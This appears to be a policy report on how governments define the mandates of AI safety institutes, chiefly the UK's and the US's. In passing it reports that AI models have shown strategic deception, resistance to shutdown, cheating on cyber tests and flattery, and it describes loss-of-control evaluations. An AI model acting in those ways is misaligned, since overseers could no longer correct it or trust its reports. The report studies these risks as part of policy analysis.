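# How governments set the mandate of AI safety institutes: safety, security and national capability

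## What these bodies are and what a mandate decides

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models, studies the risks and reports its findings to ministers, to the companies that build the models and, in part, to the public. The United Kingdom launched the first one in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, and the United States announced its own the same week. Japan followed in February 2024, and about a dozen governments now have such a body or have promised one. Their names vary and keep changing. The British institute has been the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025, and the American one is on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

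An AI safety institute's mandate, or remit, is what its government tells it to do. Governments mostly agree that the state should test AI models, but they disagree about why. Some want their institute to look at any harm AI might do, while others want it to keep to threats to national security. Several also expect it to help the country's own AI firms or to support domestic models and computing power.

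### What an institute does

Most of the institutes' work is based on evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks and observe what it can do and how it behaves. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* and found that evaluations were central to all three, with research, standards and international cooperation built around them.

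*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, describes four planned kinds of evaluation. Testers would check whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or obtain a biological or chemical weapon. They would examine effects on society, such as manipulation, biased outputs and damage to trust in institutions. They would try to break the model's safeguards. They would also look for signs of possible loss of control, such as the ability to deceive operators or copy itself without human help. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop it. Any of this testing is usually called pre-deployment testing if it takes place before the developer releases the model.

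Evaluators can underestimate what a system can do, as the founding paper warned. This is one reason institutes also research safeguards and better tests. UK AISI, for instance, has worked on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

Institutes also write guidance. In 2024 the American body drafted advice for developers on misuse, covering how to describe likely threats, where to set risk thresholds and how to guard a model against theft. Advice to ministers is less visible, though some is public. For example, UK AISI's two directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on November 30.

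Work with counterparts abroad matters most to countries that cannot do all the testing themselves. Japan planned from the start to draw on other institutes' evaluations and, as Araujo and colleagues report, ruled out doing its own research and development. After UK AISI showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, Britain's then technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

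### How it differs from a regulator and from a research funder

A regulator can make a company hand over documents, change a product or pay a fine. Most AI safety institutes can do none of this. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not certify any system as safe. The institute sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, and point out that it has no legal power to compel companies to share anything. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is harsher, arguing that developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time and the institute would have no recourse.

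That may overstate how free the developers are. Araujo and colleagues suggest that government status has probably helped institutes negotiate access, because a company that refuses may bring stricter rules on itself. They also think that having no regulatory powers has helped the institutes stay small, quick and out of some political fights. The European Union gave its AI Office regulatory powers. The office tests general-purpose models and attends the same international meetings as the institutes, so most lists include it, but it also enforces the AI Act, under which fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

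A research funder chooses projects and pays other people to carry them out. The AI Security Institute does some of this, with more than £15 million in grants, but it also has a budget of £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff and access to models for testing before their public release. A separate British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds AI safety research at arm's length through its Safeguarded AI programme. Some of the institute's work would be hard to contract out, because testing whether a model helps with weapons requires very sensitive knowledge. According to the institute's founding paper, only governments can run such tests.

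### Three aims

An institute has a safety aim if its job is to prevent harm from AI, including harm to society, whether the cause is an accident, loss of control or anything else. The UK's 2023 definition of AI safety is about as broad as a definition can be. It covers deliberate and accidental harms, whether physical, psychological, social or economic, at any scale from one individual to the whole world.

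A security aim is narrower. It means preventing serious harm to the nation or the public, mainly from hostile or criminal use of AI, such as cyberattacks and weapons.

A competitiveness aim concerns advantage more than harm: it means helping a country's AI firms, standards and exports succeed against foreign rivals.

Preventing a model from giving a would-be terrorist usable help with a pathogen serves both safety and security, so an institute with either aim would test for it. If an AI system that manages part of an electricity grid fails accidentally, that is a safety matter, and a security matter only if security is defined broadly. If a foreign model is winning customers from domestic ones, only the competitiveness aim applies. Loss of control is harder to classify. It needs no hostile actor, but the damage could be as great as that of any attack, so a government that adopts a security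 aim still has to decide whether to include it.

The meaning of "security" has also changed. In the 2023 founding paper, "AI security" meant protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. The UK government included both safety and security in the institute's scope and planned to draw on defence and national security experts, but it was not announcing a national security institute.

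The Center for AI Policy explains in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that in English "safety" covers the prevention of harm in general, while "security" usually implies an adversary. Chinese has one word, ānquán, for both, so it does not allow this argument. Anyone translating a Chinese institute's title into English has to choose between "safety" and "security" where the original does not, so an English reader should not put much weight on the choice.

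### Three meanings of "capability"

Much confusion about mandates comes from the word "capability", which can mean three things. Model capability is what an AI model can do, which evaluations measure. Assessment capacity is the staff, tools, computing power and access that a government needs to assess AI systems. Sovereign capability is a country's own AI models, computing power, firms and skills, under its own control.

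Official texts shift between these meanings of "capability". In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that early factory laws failed because the state "lacked the capability to enforce them", meaning the state's own competence. Narayan soon went on to mention "increasingly capable models", and then said that Britain will play its part abroad "by virtue of our capability". It is unclear whether "our capability" means the expertise of UK AISI or the strength of British technology.

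In 2023 the UK government formally separated the two meanings of "capability". The new institute would test what models can do, while "strengthening the UK's capabilities in AI", which had been part of the job of the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, stayed with the parent department. The separation was never complete, because testing needs computing power, and the institute has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion that also serves British research at large.

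Founding an institute does not by itself give a state much capacity to assess AI. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the World Internet Conference examined how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. It found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation. The study relied on public information, so it may have missed classified work. The gap is still believable, because hiring people who can test a frontier model takes much longer than announcing an institute.

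### Five questions every mandate answers

However long or vague a mandate is, it settles five things, sometimes by leaving them out.

1. Which risks does the body cover? The UK's 2023 list ran from weapons to biased outputs. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page that carries the current American mandate, directs the body to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the agency that houses CAISSI.)

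2. Which tasks does it perform? Japan's institute surveys AI safety, examines evaluation methods and creates standards. CAISSI tests models too, but it also assesses foreign competition in AI and searches rivals' systems for hidden backdoors.

3. Which powers does it have? The British and American bodies work through voluntary agreements with developers. The EU's AI Office has the law behind it.

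4. Who benefits? The UK institute's original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". CAISSI represents American interests abroad, which includes guarding US technology against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome.

5. To whom does it report? UK AISI has always sat inside a ministry, and in July 2026 the government moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, as it announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Parliament has a weaker hold. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation.

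The answers affect one another. A body with a long list of risks to cover but no powers can examine only what developers let it see. A body that mainly serves industry may find it hard to publish bad news about a domestic firm.

### Where governments write the answers down

The documents that settle these questions differ greatly in authority. Press notices have the least, because a minister can replace one whenever the policy changes. The American institute began with a press notice, the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The department used another, the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), to announce the institute's first change of name and purpose.

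Ministers also inform the legislature by letter. On November 2, 2023, Donelan told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the taskforce was becoming a permanent institute. She attached the policy paper that set out the institute's functions and scope, and did not ask Parliament for a vote.

An executive order is a US president's directive to federal agencies, and it binds them until a president revokes or replaces it. The Commerce Department founded its institute to help carry out duties that President Biden had given the department by executive order earlier that week.

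A statute is much harder to undo, because ministers cannot change it alone. A body has a statutory basis when a law passed by the legislature creates it or sets its tasks. The EU's AI Office gets its enforcement powers from the AI Act. In Britain, a proposed Frontier AI Bill would have made evaluations compulsory, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026.

An institute's budget determines how much of its mandate it can carry out. The American and British institutes had broadly similar stated aims, but Congress provided $10 million to set up the American one, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*, while the British one inherited a taskforce that had started with £100 million. By late 2024 the American institute had around a dozen staff.

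### Reading a mandate

Outside observers can read the same change in opposite ways. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, records the UK's change of name (under the wrong month) as a broadening of the mandate. The Center for AI Policy called it a potentially dangerous narrowing. Applying the five questions to the mandate's wording takes longer than judging by the institute's name, but it gives both sides specific points to disagree about.

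The AI Security Institute states on its website that its mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". The wording doesn't limit which risks the institute covers, which is surprising for a body with "security" in its name. The institute's task is to produce understanding, so preventing harm falls to whoever uses that understanding. The plural "governments" extends the beneficiaries beyond Britain. The mission statement includes nothing about powers or reporting, and a reader has to look to the Cabinet Office for information on reporting.

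The opening line of the American mandate is very different. NIST describes CAISSI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research, with the purpose of "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial SI systems". ("SI", for super intelligence, is the current administration's term for AI of every kind.) Industry comes first among the beneficiaries. "Harnessing" suggests competitiveness and "securing" suggests security, but the line doesn't mention accidents or harm to society. The verb for the task is "facilitate", which fits a body that needs a developer's consent. The specific risks and tasks appear in the clauses below the opening line.

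The table gives the current aims of five of the main bodies, shortened from official descriptions.

| Body | Founded | Host | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Cabinet Office; until July 2026, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI |
| US CAISSI | November 2023 (announced) | NIST, Department of Commerce | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI |
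| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Support the government with surveys on AI safety, evaluation methods and standards |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Apply the AI Act, including its rules for general-purpose models |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 (announced) | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Ensure the ethical and safe application of AI models |

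## The case for a broad safety mandate

Supporters of a broad mandate think an AI safety institute should examine any serious harm AI can cause, intended or not. The British and American governments both took this view in 2023 but had moved away from it by mid-2025.

### Why cover every kind of harm

Some of the worst harms AI might cause don't require an attacker. As AI systems improve, companies and governments will probably let them make more decisions, and a system that malfunctions in a water network, a financial market or a battle could do enormous damage. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compares a remit that covers only misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the plane is safe. It adds that AI models have already shown strategic deception and resistance to shutdown, which are faults in the system itself.

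Social harms from AI usually have no attacker. An official who buys biased software to screen benefit claims is more likely to be careless than malicious, but the people it wrongly turns down are harmed either way. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, points to a series of scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He thinks the public may turn against AI if governments ignore such risks.

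Risks are also hard to sort into kinds before testing. In 2023 the UK government put persuasion under two of its four headings, as an ability that could help a malicious actor and as an effect on society. A single experiment on how far a model can shift people's opinions would inform both. Skill at finding security flaws in software helps criminals, and it would also help an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. The government wanted the institute to prevent surprises and warned that dangerous abilities may "emerge unexpectedly". That possibility is a reason to hesitate before fixing the list of risks in advance.

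The public pays for the institute, so a person who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty model has as good a claim on its attention as the victim of a cyberattack. Developers are unlikely to test enough for such harms themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which draws on conversations with dozens of people in the field, reports that commercial incentives lead companies to test for performance and for problems that could embarrass them, even where other problems matter more to society. This is a good reason for some public body to look into social harms, but that body could be a regulator rather than the institute.

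### The British founding paper

The UK government's definition of AI safety covered harms whether "deliberate or accidental". At the launch, the government promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely" (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*).

The long list of social harms included psychological effects, loss of privacy, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy. Testers cannot find all of these in a laboratory, so the government planned to study some of them after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people use the model. The mandate also covered single-task systems that could do great harm. The research might include tools for spotting bias in training data and ways to stop personalised assistants from trapping people in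 filter bubbles. The public might also get a formal way to report harm.

The government's reasons for doing all this work itself were stronger for some risks than for others. Its clearest reason, that national security tests require secret knowledge, does not apply to bias or filter bubbles. For social harms, it relied on the general point that someone should check the companies' work "independent of commercial pressures".

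That imbalance may help to explain a later dispute. In February 2025 the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus "from the start has been on security". Meyer (2025) reports the remark in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* and points out that the institute had also worked on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on both. Hogarth may be right about where most of the effort went, but the written remit was clearly wider.

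### The first American mandate

In the United States, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. In it, he warned that irresponsible use of AI could "exacerbate societal harms such as fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. The order's eight principles applied across the federal government and included support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy.

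Biden's order gave much of the testing work to the Secretary of Commerce and NIST, and this part of the order put more emphasis on security. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and start work on benchmarks, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the examples. The order's definitions were broader, and included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" among the flaws that testers should look for when they attack a system, a practice called red-teaming. Its category for the most dangerous general models, "dual-use foundation models", covered models that could help people make weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception.

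The US Department of Commerce set up US AISI partly to give researchers a place to "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". In May 2024, the department released a strategy for the institute and a plan for a global network of such bodies, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The American National Standards Institute's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes the scope as "the spectrum of risks", including those to "national security, public safety, and individual rights".

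Biden set out the mandate most fully in an October 2024 memorandum, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. He named "deliberate misuse and accidents" as sources of risk and told the institute to test for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". The tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, but only "as appropriate". The institute had 180 days to seek to test at least two frontier models for threats to national security and to write guidance on social risks such as harassment and impersonation. The memorandum set no deadline for civil rights tests.

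On which risks to cover, then, the two countries largely agreed. The table gives their answers to the other four questions.

| Question | UK institute, from November 2023 | US AISI, 2023 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Evaluate advanced AI, do basic safety research, help governments, companies and the public share information | Test models before and after release, write guidance for developers, develop benchmarks |
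| Powers | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | None of its own, but the Commerce Department could demand reports on the largest models |
| Who benefits | "The UK and humanity" | Mainly Americans, though Biden also wanted AI to benefit "the whole world" |
| Reports to | Ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST and the Commerce Department; from October 2024 also the President, at least once a year |

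The department could demand reports under the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying the national defence. Companies had to disclose their training plans, their red-teaming results and how they protected a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

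US AISI had little time to use its mandate. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that by the autumn of 2024 it had assembled a safety consortium of about 280 members, signed agreements with leading developers and completed pre-deployment testing of one new model. Without needing a vote in Congress, President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and issued a further order (Federal Register, 2025) telling officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's.

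### What the critics of narrowing said

The British government narrowed its AI safety institute's remit in February 2025, when it renamed the institute and ruled out work on "bias or freedom of speech". Critics disliked the change for reasons that differed from one another.

Birtwistle was concerned about people harmed by biased systems. The government had promised to tackle such harms through the institute, and it was now unclear who would. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, feared that the big internet platforms would end up making decisions about training data. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) points to major consequences abroad as well, because Britain had led much of the international work on AI safety. The Center for Data Innovation was also critical but didn't want a broad safety remit.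 In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), it called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good ways of using AI.

The Center for AI Policy accepted that the merits of preventing bias were open to debate, but objected that the new remit covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator" and so excluded malfunctions. That reading was slightly too strict. Ten days after the renaming, the government told Parliament that it was also "aware of the risks of tomorrow" and cited a scientific report's warning about AI systems without people to direct them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The statement left room for the institute to work on loss of control but did not require it to.

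Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was worried about the UK institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. At the time, AI companies were moving their most advanced models into national security work. Those models have security holes, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf fears that testing "under the banner of security" will be superficial and will pass systems before they are ready, which would leave the country less secure. Khlaaf proposes independent evaluation, "insulated from industry partnerships".

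Khlaaf gives no example of a lenient test, and the government had planned to use defence experts from the start, since few other people know enough about weapons. But an evaluator that works closely with a likely buyer has a conflict of interest, and a longer list of risks would not remove it. Biden's memorandum partly separated evaluator from buyer by keeping US AISI out of judging whether AI systems suited the government's own national security uses. The drawback was that this judgment fell to the agencies that wanted the systems.

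### Objections and replies

A small institute cannot do good research on everything from pathogens to filter bubbles. US AISI, for example, had a small budget. When a House committee considered a bill to authorise the institute's funding in September 2024, Representative Stevens offered an amendment to argue that $10 million was too little. DLA Piper (2024) reports that Representative Lucas did not want to "hand over a blank check".

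Supporters can reply that a broad mandate sets out what an institute may study but leaves it free to choose what comes first. The UK government expected its institute to "adjust its activities" as the field changed, and Biden's deadlines for testing covered only security. But if work on social harms is always put off, the public gets little more than a promise. More money would help: the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that established safety regimes in other industries typically cost over £100 million a year to run, and suggests that levies on AI companies could pay for a similar regime for AI.

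Another worry is that a broad mandate would duplicate the work of existing regulators. Britain's data protection and equality regulators, for instance, can already act on privacy and discrimination whether or not AI is involved. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks the regulators and the AI safety institute need each other. A health or finance regulator knows its sector but may lack the skill to examine a model that hundreds of products share. The AI safety institute has that skill, but testing a model shows little about the safety of a product that uses it, because so much depends on where and how people use the product. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wants the AI safety institute to develop tests with the regulators.

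That reply is a large concession, because it makes the regulators' knowledge essential for judging social harm. In 2025, though, a gap in oversight looked more likely than an overlap. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias and had received no answer by the time of publication.

Measurement is a harder problem for a broad mandate. A test of hacking ability can have a clear result, because the model either breaks into the system or fails. Fairness has several mathematical definitions, and an imperfect model can't satisfy all of them at once when, for example, two groups repay loans at different rates. Araujo and colleagues report that some researchers also argue that the institutes' usual methods cover bias poorly.

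But AI evaluation as a whole suffers from "a lack of robust standards and practices", as Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute says in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Developers can train a model on the questions in a test, and a small change after testing can undo a safeguard. If poor measures were a reason to drop a subject, institutes would have to drop much of their security testing too. In 2023 the UK government more sensibly suggested research into measuring AI's "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" on society. Such research can only partly solve the problem of testing for bias, because people disagree about what a fair decision is. Testing for nerve agents is simpler, because nearly everyone agrees that a model should not help to make one, and testers need only find out whether it does.

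This disagreement also exposes an institute to charges of censorship. An institute that tests for bias and misinformation has to define them, and opponents see this as the government telling companies what their models may say. In the summer of 2024, MeriTalk reports, Senator Ted Cruz attacked a bill to give US AISI a statutory basis. He said it "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", and objected that NIST's guidance counted misinformation and "systemic biases" among the risks of AI. Republicans promised in their platform that year to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Rep. Harriet Hageman was still making the charge of censorship in 2026. In her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, she supports the bill by citing a House subcommittee's finding that the Biden administration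 had coerced developers into suppressing content.

In the institute's defence, it could not order a developer to change anything, and Biden had listed freedom of expression among the rights its tests should address. The bill Cruz attacked had several Republican sponsors and passed the committee on a voice vote. Even so, the lack of formal powers is only a partial defence, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a finding as an instruction.

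Tying the social part of the remit to existing law would be safer. Biden's order referred to "unlawful discrimination", which legislatures and courts have spent decades defining. Misinformation has no comparable definition, and an institute that tested for it would find its tests much harder to defend. Britain has yet to settle who should define these terms. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants any AI bill to settle who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

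## The case for a security mandate

A government can avoid a dispute over what counts as bias by excluding the subject from its institute's work. Britain did this on February 14, 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Supporters of a security mandate want a small public body to concentrate on the most serious threats, especially those that only a state can assess.

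### The decision of February 2025

Kyle gave Parliament the details ten days later in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), and wrote the same day to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology (Kyle, 2025). He named the same threats in both: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

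He was less consistent about the exclusions. He told Onwurah that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which reads as a new limit. In the statement, he said that the team's work already "doesn't centre on" free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and that the new name better reflected the priorities it had always had.

Kyle also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects that included AI-made images of child sexual abuse. He instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can run and alter it. The institute needs a company's consent to examine an unreleased model, but it can download an open one from any country. A year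 earlier, in a paper on its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had planned to consider openly released systems, so Kyle's instruction changed the emphasis of its work more than the scope.

Kyle's department kept responsibility for bias and discrimination. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge would support the development of "socio-technical solutions" to them, and its work on AI assurance would help organisations adopt AI safely. This only partly answered Meyer's question to the government about who would now deal with bias, because Kyle did not say that either programme would test the most advanced models for it, as the institute had been expected to do under its 2023 remit.

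The mandate still loosely covered loss of control. Kyle told both Onwurah and Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves", but he told only Parliament that the institute was "critical" to dealing with them.

### Why put security first

Kyle bases his case on the state's duty to keep citizens safe, which he called "the main job of any government" in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that announced the new name. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* agreed that work on national security risks is "an essential duty of any government" and objected only to what the government had left out. Kyle also tied the duty to economic growth, arguing that people will adopt AI more readily if they trust the state to deal with its dangers. He told Onwurah that the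 change matched what the public expects of such a body, but cited no survey.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, includes severity among the criteria for choosing subjects. The institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or pose threats to national security", that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and that a government-backed body is best placed to work on. Later in the document, "or" becomes "and". The difference could matter a good deal, because a collapse in employment caused by AI could qualify under the first wording but would also have to endanger national security under the second. The institute's list of subjects fits the first, looser wording.

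Kyle added that the danger was growing, citing "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI abilities that matter most to national security. The institute had measured an earlier part of that trend. Between 2021 and 2023, language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60%. Answering questions is very different from making a pathogen, and the institute also found that chatbots were often wrong and might leave a novice worse off than a web search would.

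Security harms also suit testing, because testers can work backwards from an attack. For cyber risks, the institute and its security partners first identify ways AI could help someone do serious damage and work out which skills a model would need. The institute then builds tasks of increasing difficulty, up to roughly the level of a human expert. It had more than 80 automated cyber tests by May 2025. Specialists also probe each model by hand, since automated tests often fail to reveal a model's full abilities.

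But the institute had shown that it could also test for bias, with results at least as clear as those of most hacking tests. For the Bletchley summit in 2023, its researchers invented teenagers with various interests and asked a language model to recommend careers for them, to see whether the advice changed with the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian.

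The experiment cannot show how large a gap is acceptable or what a developer should do about it. Kyle's phrase "deciding what counts as bias" points to that difficulty. The better argument for the exclusion is therefore that a technical body inside government may not be the right authority to make such judgments, even if it can measure the gap accurately.

Some of the work Kyle favoured is at least as hard to measure as bias. To test whether models help with crime, the institute and its government partners wrote requests for technical assistance, some openly criminal and some ambiguous, and reworded them many times. One request was for a way to embezzle from a company without alerting the auditors. A language model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these early tests used only text, allowed only one exchange and measured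 only whether the model complied. A model could comply with many of the requests and still give a competent fraudster little useful help.

A stronger argument for a security mandate is that it brings the institute closer to people who know about real threats. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helps it judge models' scientific abilities, and the Home Office and the police know how criminals operate. A test based on a mistaken idea of how an attack happens would be worthless, and outside researchers are unlikely to be able to correct the mistake. But a security mandate also brings secrecy. The institute's agenda leaves out its chemical and biological work, so the public cannot check the tests that may matter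 most.

Supporters can also point to agreement between the British parties. A Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, founded the institute, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it. In November 2026 Labour's Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Sunak deserved credit for the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the United States, Republicans had targeted the first institute because of its link with bias and misinformation. A mandate that leaves out speech gives opponents less to attack. But Burnham was praising a decision made in 2023, when the British institute's remit was still broad, so the consensus there may owe little to the later narrowing of its remit.

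### Did the work narrow?

In February 2025, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* predicted that it would give up work on bias, free speech "and the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. The article linked the decision to Britain's refusal that week to sign a declaration on ethical AI at the Paris summit.

The AI Security Institute's blog allows a rough check. It lists 25 posts from February 2024 up to the renaming and 72 from then until October 26, 2026. The table puts each post under one heading, based on the main subject of its title and summary. Posts about testing methods, software tools, partnerships and general progress go under "methods and organisation", even if they touch on a particular risk. The right-hand columns show the work areas the institute itself named at different times. "Alignment" here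 means getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

| Main subject | Posts before | Posts after | Work area, February 2024 | Work areas, May 2025 to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 9 | Part of misuse | Cyber misuse |
| Chemical and biological | 1 | 2 | Part of misuse | Dual-use science |
| Other crime | 0 | 3 | None | Criminal misuse |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 | 6 | Safeguards | Safeguards |
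| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 18 | Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems; later alignment, control and autonomy |
| Persuasion and social effects | 2 | 9 | Societal impacts | Human influence; societal resilience |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | One study, under societal impacts | None |
| Methods and organisation | 18 | 25 | Not a risk area | Not a risk area |
| Total | 25 | 72 | | |

After the renaming, loss of control and alignment became the largest subject, with 18 of the 47 posts that deal with a particular risk (38%). Cyber and other crime together account for 12. Three of the 18 arguably belong under cyber instead. Two of these concern what AI agents can do from inside a sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run them, and one concerns models that cheat in cyber tests. Leaving out all three would still put loss of control ahead, by 15 posts to 12.

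The comparison with the earlier period is weak. The institute's first-year posts mostly introduced the institute, and the seven on particular risks are too few to show a pattern. AI agents also became far more capable after 2024, which would have prompted more research on loss of control whatever the institute was called. Counting blog posts doesn't measure effort either, since a notice about a new partner counts as much as a year of experiments. The count for chemical and biological work is the least reliable, because the institute keeps much of that work secret. Still, the later posts include 27 on loss of control and social effects, which is enough to refute Computing's forecast that the institute would turn to cybersecurity and crime.

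The change in the institute's work areas supports the same conclusion. Three months after the renaming, it listed societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. It planned to study harms that can occur without an attacker: overreliance on AI, market instability caused by interacting AI agents, unreliable outputs that endanger health, and disruption to jobs. Part of this was relabelling, because the institute had been studying social impacts since 2024 and had offered grants for related research that October. Even so, the institute would be unlikely to advertise a new programme on social harms if it were retreating from them.

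Research on persuasion also survived, perhaps because Kyle defined security broadly. He wanted to protect Britain from people who would use AI against its "institutions, democratic values, and way of life". A September 2025 study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters fits that description, though it also comes close to the forbidden subject of speech. The institute has also studied flattery by chatbots, and its agenda includes the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with them. These topics fit less well, because a person who grows too attached to a chatbot is not under attack in any ordinary sense.

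Bias is the only subject that disappeared from the institute's work, and the institute had largely left it before Kyle excluded it. The career experiment appeared in the institute's general paper on evaluations, so the table counts that post under methods. In the same paper, the institute planned to give particular attention to psychological effects and effects on what people believe. By October 2024 the AI Security Institute, still under its old name, was describing its work on social impacts in terms of manipulated beliefs and the quality of AI advice. Kyle's decision made it much harder for the institute to return to studying bias.

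### What the institute found

The best-known results concern hacking. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had found an eight-month doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months means nearly a threefold increase in a year, while doubling every five months means more than a fivefold one. The institute calls its set of cyber tasks "narrow", so these figures measure progress on its tests and only indirectly indicate the danger to a real hospital or bank.

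Kyle's instruction to test models from anywhere also led the institute to compare open models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. AI Security Institute researchers found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone who holds an open model's weights can train away its safeguards, and nobody can recall the model once it is released. The gap is therefore roughly how long defenders have after a dangerous skill appears in a closed model before it appears in an open one.

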